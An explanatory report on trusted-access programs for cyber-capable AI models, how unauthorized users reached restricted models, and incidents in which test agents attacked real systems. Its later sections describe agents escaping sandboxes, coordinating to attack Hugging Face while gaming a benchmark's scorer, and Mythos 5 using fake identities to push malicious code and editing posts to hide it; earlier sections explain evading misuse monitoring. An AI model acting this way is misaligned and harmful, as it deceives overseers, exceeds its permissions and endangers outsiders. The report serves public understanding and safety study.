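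The need for such a program grew as the public models improved. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German security blogger van de Meer describes a coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 broke off its answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. Van de Meer applied to the program the same day.

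On October 6 Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. These models had been much harder to get. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own organization's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The details come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's rules for applicants.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
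|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

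A hospital's security team could use Defense access to confirm that a reported flaw affects its servers. It would need Red Team access to have the model write attack tools and try to break in, as a criminal would. Specialized access is for the few teams that run such attacks on systems like flight software or the networks banks use to pay each other. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify for it. No tier allows uses such as extortion, mass destruction of data or knocking services offline.

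Membership also covers "new models moving forward". This spares users from reapplying every few months, but Anthropic is then approving people for models whose abilities it doesn't yet know. A two-day check that is adequate for Mythos 5.1 may not be for a model released a year later.

Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in all three tiers and has a separate program for life scientists, while OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind for that field. Keeping the fields apart makes sense because applicants need different evidence for each. A certificate in penetration testing (authorized test attacks) shows that someone knows how to handle an exploit, but not that their laboratory can safely handle a virus.

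### What the controls can and can't detect

**Identity verification** ties an account to a real person or organization. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply a legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. These checks can catch invented people and shell companies, and can discourage misuse because criminals don't want to be identified. They can't reveal what a real person intends, so a dishonest employee of a respectable firm would pass them.

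They also reveal little about who uses the account afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore require stronger logins, and Anthropic makes members replace access keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the Defense tier. It asks organizations only to "attest" to many other protections, which is weaker than an inspection. None of this helps with people who get in through someone else's access, as a group on Discord did.

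**Contracts** set limits that the software can't enforce. By default, Anthropic's program covers security work on a member's own systems and independent research into security flaws, conducted within the program's rules. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, for example, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished, reviewed work. The contract defines violations and gives the lab grounds to act on them, but the lab needs other ways to detect them.

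Contract terms can also get in the way of defense. At first, Glasswing's members could not share their findings outside the program. Quartz (2026) reports that the members had pushed for this rule, partly because they feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. Its purpose was understandable, but it was a bad rule for a project meant to protect everyone's software. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". In May, under pressure from lawmakers and others, Anthropic let members share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure.

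Hosted access helps most with logging. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that logging lets a developer spot unusual activity and investigate abuse. Logs could show an account suddenly working around the clock, or a user asking for ransomware. They are much less useful for telling an authorized test from a real attack, because the two can look the same until someone checks who owns the target. Red Team members have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model can't observe that approval.

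Without **data retention**, a lab has no records to investigate later. Anthropic requires it by default so that it can look for misuse spread over many conversations. Some organizations are exempt and can use the program internally with no retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. A bank or government agency may have good reasons to keep its weaknesses secret from an AI company, but these arrangements mean that the lab knows least about some of its most sensitive users and has to trust them to notice misuse by their own staff.

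Labs can also have less information when their models are used through other companies' platforms. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that it may know less about the user, setting and purpose of a request made through a third-party platform, and that it may limit access there. Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized access through third-party apps. It also restricts the program on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review the automated safety warnings. For now, only organizations with a retention exemption can use the program there. This is consistent, since those organizations have already persuaded Anthropic to accept less oversight, but it leaves very little oversight of their use.

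**Withdrawal** of access depends on the other controls working. Anthropic can narrow or end a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some limits are enforced automatically. For example, if an organization using Anthropic's developer console has more Red Team users than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Misuse by a trusted user is harder for software to detect, and a careful insider may have already misused the model by the time anyone reads the log.

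Together, these controls are good at excluding anonymous users and tracing misuse once someone suspects it. They are weakest against a verified user who makes plausible requests about a system they aren't authorized to access.

### Choosing members or setting criteria

OpenAI presented its program as the more open alternative. It wanted "clear, objective criteria" instead of arbitrary decisions about who gets access, and it planned to automate more of the checks. A week after Glasswing began, Axios quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

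The case for objective criteria is strong. A small hospital can't wait for an AI company to decide that it matters, and a company that picks members by hand will tend to think of the large firms it already knows. Glasswing's launch partners were all American, and several were among the richest companies in the world. Published criteria also let a rejected applicant see which requirements it didn't meet and apply again.

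But in April, Anthropic was restricting a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor, while OpenAI was mostly loosening the refusals of a model it already sold. Checking the identity of thousands of people may be adequate for OpenAI's release but reckless for Anthropic's. OpenAI's practice has been closer to Anthropic's for more capable models. It limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users and started with a small group for Astra's most dangerous functions.

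Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, more than a hand-picked list could handle. Its October rules list the documents applicants need, how long a decision should take and when they can reapply (after seven days). Meeting the listed requirements for Red Team access still doesn't guarantee approval, but applicants now know what those requirements are. I think combining written criteria for most defenders with individual review for the few uses where one mistake could be disastrous is better than either company's original approach.

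### Who is left out

Small open-source projects are the hardest case because volunteers maintain code that large companies depend on, often without a security team or money for a long search for flaws. At launch, Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for access through a separate program and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation welcomed the project as help for maintainers facing a possible flood of AI-discovered flaws. The foundation was a launch partner and some of the money passed through it, so its praise is weak evidence of how projects outside its reach fared.

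Access was also a problem for smaller companies. JPMorganChase was in Glasswing from the first day, while community and regional banks had no direct access to the model. Larger banks shared some findings with them, according to Quartz. That helps with software that both use, but a small bank still can't use the model to check a system only it has.

The October rules improve access for independent researchers but limit them to the Defense tier, where they can use Mythos to confirm flaws. Only organizations can get the Red Team tier, where the model will write exploits. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, which rules out many people who work alone. Losing access to exploit writing matters because a software maker may ignore a reported flaw until someone shows that it is exploitable. Anthropic's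 caution is also understandable, because an individual has no employer to run a background check or notice odd behavior.

Even approved users complain of being blocked. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because its predecessor kept refusing researchers' requests. Anthropic warns members that its filters may still block work their tier allows.

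The June expansion brought many foreign organizations into Glasswing, but *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted US organizations until October. If so, some foreign partners may have had only older models until then. Anthropic and the US government also jointly review every application for Specialized access, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). A foreign electricity company might hesitate to describe its weak points in such an application.

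The labs' main answer is to give people the results of a model's work without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic's business customers can instead have Mythos scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a program that sends engineers to organizations that protect equipment such as power and water systems. OpenAI also offers free scans for open-source projects and lets approved security companies build its models into their products.

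For a maintainer who just wants safer code, a free scan may be better than access to the model, since it requires less skill and no identity check for exploit work. It is less useful to a researcher who examines other people's products, or to a defender with an unusual system that the standard tool can't handle. It also lets the lab decide which projects get help and what kind.

Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers and conditions for access instead of developers, with an international standards body to coordinate them. Anthropic suggested in April that large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing might eventually belong in an independent organization. An independent body would help address the complaint that companies are picking winners, and a foreign applicant might trust it more than a review involving the US government. But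 it would not make applicants' intentions easier to verify. It would also need staff who can judge a penetration tester's evidence in days, when Anthropic is already behind on its own two-week target.

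## How have people outside the list reached restricted models?

Identity checks and contracts only bind the people a lab has let in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people Anthropic had not approved started using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day the company announced Project Glasswing. The story came out two weeks later and drew on documents and a source who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, the source claimed to belong to the group, and Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

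The group could therefore almost certainly use the model. What they used it for is much less certain, because the only evidence is the same person's word.

### How the Discord group got in

The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and looked for information about unreleased AI models as a hobby. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, describes members running bots that searched websites such as GitHub for details that Anthropic and other developers had left unsecured.

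One member had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software for that job. The group also knew the format Anthropic had used for the online locations of its other models. Some of those details came from a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps train AI and works with several leading developers. Using what it knew, the group correctly guessed where Mythos Preview would be.

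The contractor's permission probably mattered more than the guess that many news reports concentrated on, because knowing a web address isn't usually enough to get into a restricted system. According to the passage Slashdot quotes, the contractor was a member of the group and already had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. So when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group used the contractor's "credentials", it probably doesn't mean a stolen password.

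Most likely, some system checked whether this person was an approved evaluator but not whether they were approved for this particular model. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it would explain why the same person told Bloomberg that the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If this is what happened, a fairly ordinary fix would be to give each evaluator permission for named models only, so that someone who guessed the location of another model would get an error message.

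The Mercor breach shows how a minor leak can become a serious one. Most people who saw the naming format could have done nothing with it, but it became useful to someone who already had a working login. Mercor also serves several AI developers, so one breach there can expose details about more than one lab's systems. A lab that vets its testers carefully may still know little about how its suppliers store such details.

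People disagreed about whose failure this was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the incident to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls, and describes it as a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. This is partly fair, but Anthropic chose which vendors could reach its unreleased models. A developer that withholds a model from the public because it is dangerous can reasonably be expected to be as cautious with its contractors.

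Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, overstated the lesson when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". A rule that a contractor promises to follow is a policy, but software that refuses requests from the wrong account is part of a system's architecture, and it might well have stopped this group. Varadarajan also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company sells a different kind of defense.

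Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, another security company, thought Anthropic's publicity had worked as a challenge, like a capture-the-flag contest. The group already hunted for unreleased models and didn't need much encouragement, but the publicity made clear to everyone which model was worth finding. Anthropic had also lost control of the announcement, since Fortune first learned of the model from details Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

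### What Anthropic confirmed

The group used Mythos Preview regularly after April 7, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Bloomberg's source said members had not asked the model to do any hacking. They had given it tasks such as building simple websites, partly because they hoped Anthropic would not notice. The source said they wanted to play with new models, not to wreak havoc.

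Anthropic confirmed less than some headlines implied. Its spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the service Anthropic's customers normally use to access its models.

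These statements address whether the intruders got into the company's computers, which is what matters after an ordinary break-in. They don't address the main worry about Mythos, which is that someone could get a working exploit from the model through normal use and do damage elsewhere without affecting Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. The public still does not know the vendor's name, how many people used the model or when they lost access. It is also unclear whether anyone has checked the group's story against records of what it asked the model to do. This should be possible, because Mythos Preview ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If the vendor's platform kept complete logs, Anthropic could say, without revealing anything useful to attackers, whether the group only built websites. If the logs were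 incomplete, that would also matter, because logging is one of the main arguments for hosted access.

The incident was also politically awkward. Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, and was arguing in part that it rigorously controls access to its most capable models, according to The Next Web. Within the government, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical US systems, did not have it, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

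### Why harmless use is little comfort

Even if the source told the truth and the group built only websites, other people could have used the same route. The Mercor data was also available to others, and many other contractors evaluate AI models. Tech Brew notes that there is no guarantee that other groups had not already got something dangerous out of the model.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was more definite. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence, and his conclusion doesn't follow from what happened. The group got in because one of its members already had a suitable job. A foreign intelligence service would also have needed someone in such a job, either by luck or by recruiting or placing them. Intelligence services do recruit and place people this way,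 so it would be unwise to assume that none of them tried.

The leaks we hear about are also probably less dangerous than the ones we don't. This one became public because a member of the group talked to a journalist and showed off the model, which a ransomware gang or a spy would have no reason to do. Hobbyists and protesters are therefore likely to be overrepresented among known leaks.

The group's caution also made it harder to catch. Anthropic was monitoring Mythos for requests that looked like hacking, and a request for a simple website wouldn't be flagged. A patient attacker could start the same way to learn whether anyone was watching. Even requests for exploits might not stand out, because approved testers make them too. A lab would learn more from signs that don't depend on what the user asks for, such as a login by someone with no reason to use the model or several people sharing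 one account.

If the source is right, monitoring deterred the group from hacking because they feared detection. A lab loses this deterrent completely when someone leaks the weights. Even with monitoring in place, it works best on people who have something to lose. A criminal who expects to lose the account within a day or two can ask for the most valuable things first. Mythos Preview could write a working exploit overnight, and this group had access for at least two weeks.

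How much the incident damaged Glasswing depends on who else gained access. The Next Web judged that the leak undermined the project's logic without entirely defeating it, which seems right. A few hobbyists with access don't remove the defenders' head start, but a capable criminal group could have removed it for the targets it chose without any Glasswing member knowing.

### Leaked weights and leaked access

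Nobody is known to have copied the model in the Mythos incident, although headlines called it a leak. The group had access to the model, which Anthropic could withdraw. Three earlier cases show how much the difference between having access and having a copy matters.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were passing the files directly between their computers, so removing any one copy achieved little. On March 10, the developer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run LLaMA on a MacBook. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, concerned that people would use the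 model for fraud, malware and harassment. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download in July.

LLaMA's leak probably gave criminals little that they could not get elsewhere, because anyone could already rent a more capable model from OpenAI. The case is more useful as evidence of how well restricted release works. Meta had vetted the recipients and set conditions, but the restriction lasted only about a week. A single upload by any recipient, or by anyone else who could get at a recipient's files, was enough to make the model public.

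The French company Mistral had a similar but smaller leak. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People suspected it came from Mistral because it performed very well and its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had given to a few customers so they could start work quickly.

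Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file to the customer who received it. Watermarks can discourage leaks and help a company decide whom to trust next time, but they can't bring a file back. Mistral didn't seriously try to recover this one, and Mensch publicly responded to the uploader by jokingly suggesting that they credit the company. That response was sensible for an old model with no special dangers, but it would be useless if the leaked model could break into computers.

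OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to its video generator, Sora. On November 26, 2024, some of them put up a web page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description and get a video back. The page sent each request to Sora using the artists' access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity, and that they needed its approval before they could share any video. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. It shut off access for all the artists after about three hours, and released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later.

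Screening is a poor defense against this kind of leak. The artists were who they said they were, and they wanted OpenAI to know what they had done. They were partly protesting the terms of the test, which were meant to keep the model under control. A lab can reduce the risk by treating its testers well, which also gives them a reason to report problems privately.

OpenAI could end the Sora leak because it had never given anyone the weights, but it did so by cutting off hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. Losing access does little harm to people making short films. It would do more harm to hospital security teams in the middle of responding to an attack, so a lab might hesitate to cut them off. A lab can avoid this dilemma if it gives each tester a separate key and can tell which one is leaking.

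Anthropic could end the Mythos leak, as OpenAI could end Sora's, but OpenAI knew about its leak almost immediately because the artists had announced it. The Discord group using Mythos tried to avoid notice and kept its access for at least two weeks, during which it could have saved any exploits the model wrote.

A leak of Mythos's weights would be much worse than any of these cases, because Anthropic could neither withdraw the model nor keep its safeguards in place. The safety of the weights depends more on the lab's security than on who is on the access list. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes a recent test of that security, in which researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems and reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and Slack messages.

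Anthropic stated that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it closed the route the same day. This is a much better result than two weeks of unnoticed access, and it suggests that Anthropic protects its most valuable files separately. But the Mercor breach is a reason to take the loss of internal messages seriously, because they can contain small details that help someone guess where to look next.

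### Stolen and resold accounts

Outsiders who don't have a friend at a contractor may be able to buy access from a reseller. Most companies use AI models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. Each customer identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. People sometimes publish these keys by accident in their code, and thieves collect them. A reseller can let many buyers use one stolen key, or open accounts under false names and rent them out.

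This trade began before the restricted cyber models. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' exposed login details to get into its AI services, then selling that access along with instructions for making harmful images. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. Anthropic said one reseller network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the data-collection requests with ordinary customers' requests, which made them harder to spot.

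Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. It makes leaked access more like leaked weights, because the lab can close the accounts but can't remove what the copying model has already learned. The copy is usually worse than the original, and 16 million exchanges is far more than a few people on Discord could collect unnoticed. If a restricted model has few users, distillation should be relatively easy to notice, provided the lab monitors the total volume across accounts.

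By November 2026 resold access had become part of ordinary cybercrime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. Developers had originally built these frameworks for authorized testing. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), by the agency's technology chief, highlights the NCSC's explanation that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

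This is good evidence that a market in illicit access exists and that attackers use it, but it is not evidence that anyone is selling access to Mythos or to OpenAI's most permissive cyber models. The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks relied on resellers and how many on open models, which need no account. It did say that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. If criminals had been heavily using a model that excels at finding unknown flaws, we might expect some attacks to have exploited such flaws, although victims and investigators could have missed them.

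For the same reason, a restricted release could have helped only to a limited extent. The NCSC thought that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organization that leaves an old key exposed can lose its data to an attacker with a mediocre model, even if access to Mythos is restricted.

Resale is still a serious problem for trusted access programs because the person using the model is not the one who passed the identity check. Anthropic's seven-day limit on access keys doesn't stop a member from selling a fresh key each week. Sellers take a considerable risk, since the lab has their names and could report them to the police. But tighter limits on public access may raise the price criminals will pay for an account without those limits, which can make such accounts more tempting to steal or sell.

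### How the odds grow with the list

Lindner thought the Mythos leak "was bound to happen". The announcement referred to organizations, but he guessed that thousands of people inside them could probably use the model, and each addition to the list made a leak more likely.

Suppose each person with access independently has a probability *p* of leaking it during the restricted period, whether through carelessness, protest or greed. The chance that none of *n* people leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 5% for a list of 50 people and 86% for a list of 2,000. The chance passes 50% at 693 people.

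| Chance that any one person leaks | 50 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody has measured the real value of *p*, so the values in the table are only illustrations, but they show how much the risk depends on it. For a list of 2,000 people to have the same 5% risk as a list of 50, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 39,000. Background checks may make people more reliable, but it is hard to believe they make them forty times more reliable. Lists this large are plausible, because Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users per organization, and 27 organizations using their full allowance would have more than 2,000 users between them.

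The calculation's weakest assumption is that people leak independently, when they actually share employers, software and suppliers. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared weakness, such as a careless vendor, lets outsiders in regardless of what users do. The risk for the list of 50 roughly doubles, from 5% to 10%, while the risk for the list of 2,000 rises by less than one percentage point. A lab with a short list should therefore worry mainly about its shared systems, because shortening the list further can't bring the risk below 5%.

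Shared causes can also make the formula overestimate the risk. In the extreme case where all 2,000 people would leak only through the same system, and that system has a 0.1% chance of failing, the total risk is 0.1% instead of 86%. But a failure would then expose everyone's access at once.

The chance of a leak also grows with time. If the 0.1% is the risk per person per month and the restriction lasts a year, even a list of 50 people has about a 45% chance of a leak. Labs therefore have reason to remove users who have finished their work, and to be skeptical of any plan that depends on keeping a model secret for a long time.

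Finally, a lab has to include in *n* everyone whose login can reach the model, even vendor staff who have never heard of the release. The contractor in the Discord group got access through work evaluating Anthropic's models, so a count of Mythos users at Glasswing's partner companies could easily have missed that person.

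## Can a restricted test do harm when no user intends any?

An access list limits who can give a model tasks, but not what the model does to complete them. This matters most for agents, models that work through long tasks on their own using software tools. In July 2026, agents attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI and during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Everyone involved had permission to use the models, and nobody had asked for an attack on a real target.

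Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if a classifier blocks its attempts, so labs often give them versions with the cyber safeguards off. Some testers also give the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. The only remaining barriers to harm are the model's own training and whatever containment the testers have built.

Some restricted testers who aren't evaluators also use similar versions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

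### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag". It wanted to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. The agents found flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, and through it they got online and left messages for each other.

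From July 10 the agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the login details for its messaging system. They then broke into part of OpenAI's research network. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) put the number of compromised services at four. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

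OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

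The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how ExploitGym scored them. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats. Some had read the published version of the test, which checks that a model found the flag by exploiting the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

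The agents were after a better test result, so we don't need to suppose they had a hidden ambition. Other hard tasks with a score could create the same incentive. Most of the harm here arose from the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. Another stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A lab that tests one agent at a time would not see agents influence each other this way.

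OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the attack. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what these findings meant. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by July 8. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

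OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It had been monitoring the written reasoning of many models during training, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that running the test without the usual protections made a very large difference.

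California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The warning signs from May will probably be important to that argument.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which an agent had to get into a simulated network. The agents did not have to escape the test environment to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

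In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

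AISI discovered this on July 28, three days after the behavior began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then shut down every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

The institute accepts some of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

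### Accidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents and later a fourth, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's setup mistakenly allowed it.

These accidents did more damage than AISI's. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and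 failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both explanations can be right, since the models had an open connection and showed poor judgment in using it.

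### What the replays found

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted its code. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers inserted into that summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not affect anyone.

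Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of 16 edits. But when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. A lab that interviews a model about its principles may therefore learn little about what the model will do 20 hours into a hard task.

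The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fake were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file that programmers commonly add to help AI coding assistants. In 17%, it argued circularly that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never allow an attack on one. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing the task, so they call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, but they lacked the training data to check.

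Anthropic reached similar conclusions in its own study, published on October 23. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows the results, along with the main reason found in each model's written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

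| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

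GPT-5.5's zero is less comforting than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same habits might get past the obstacles.

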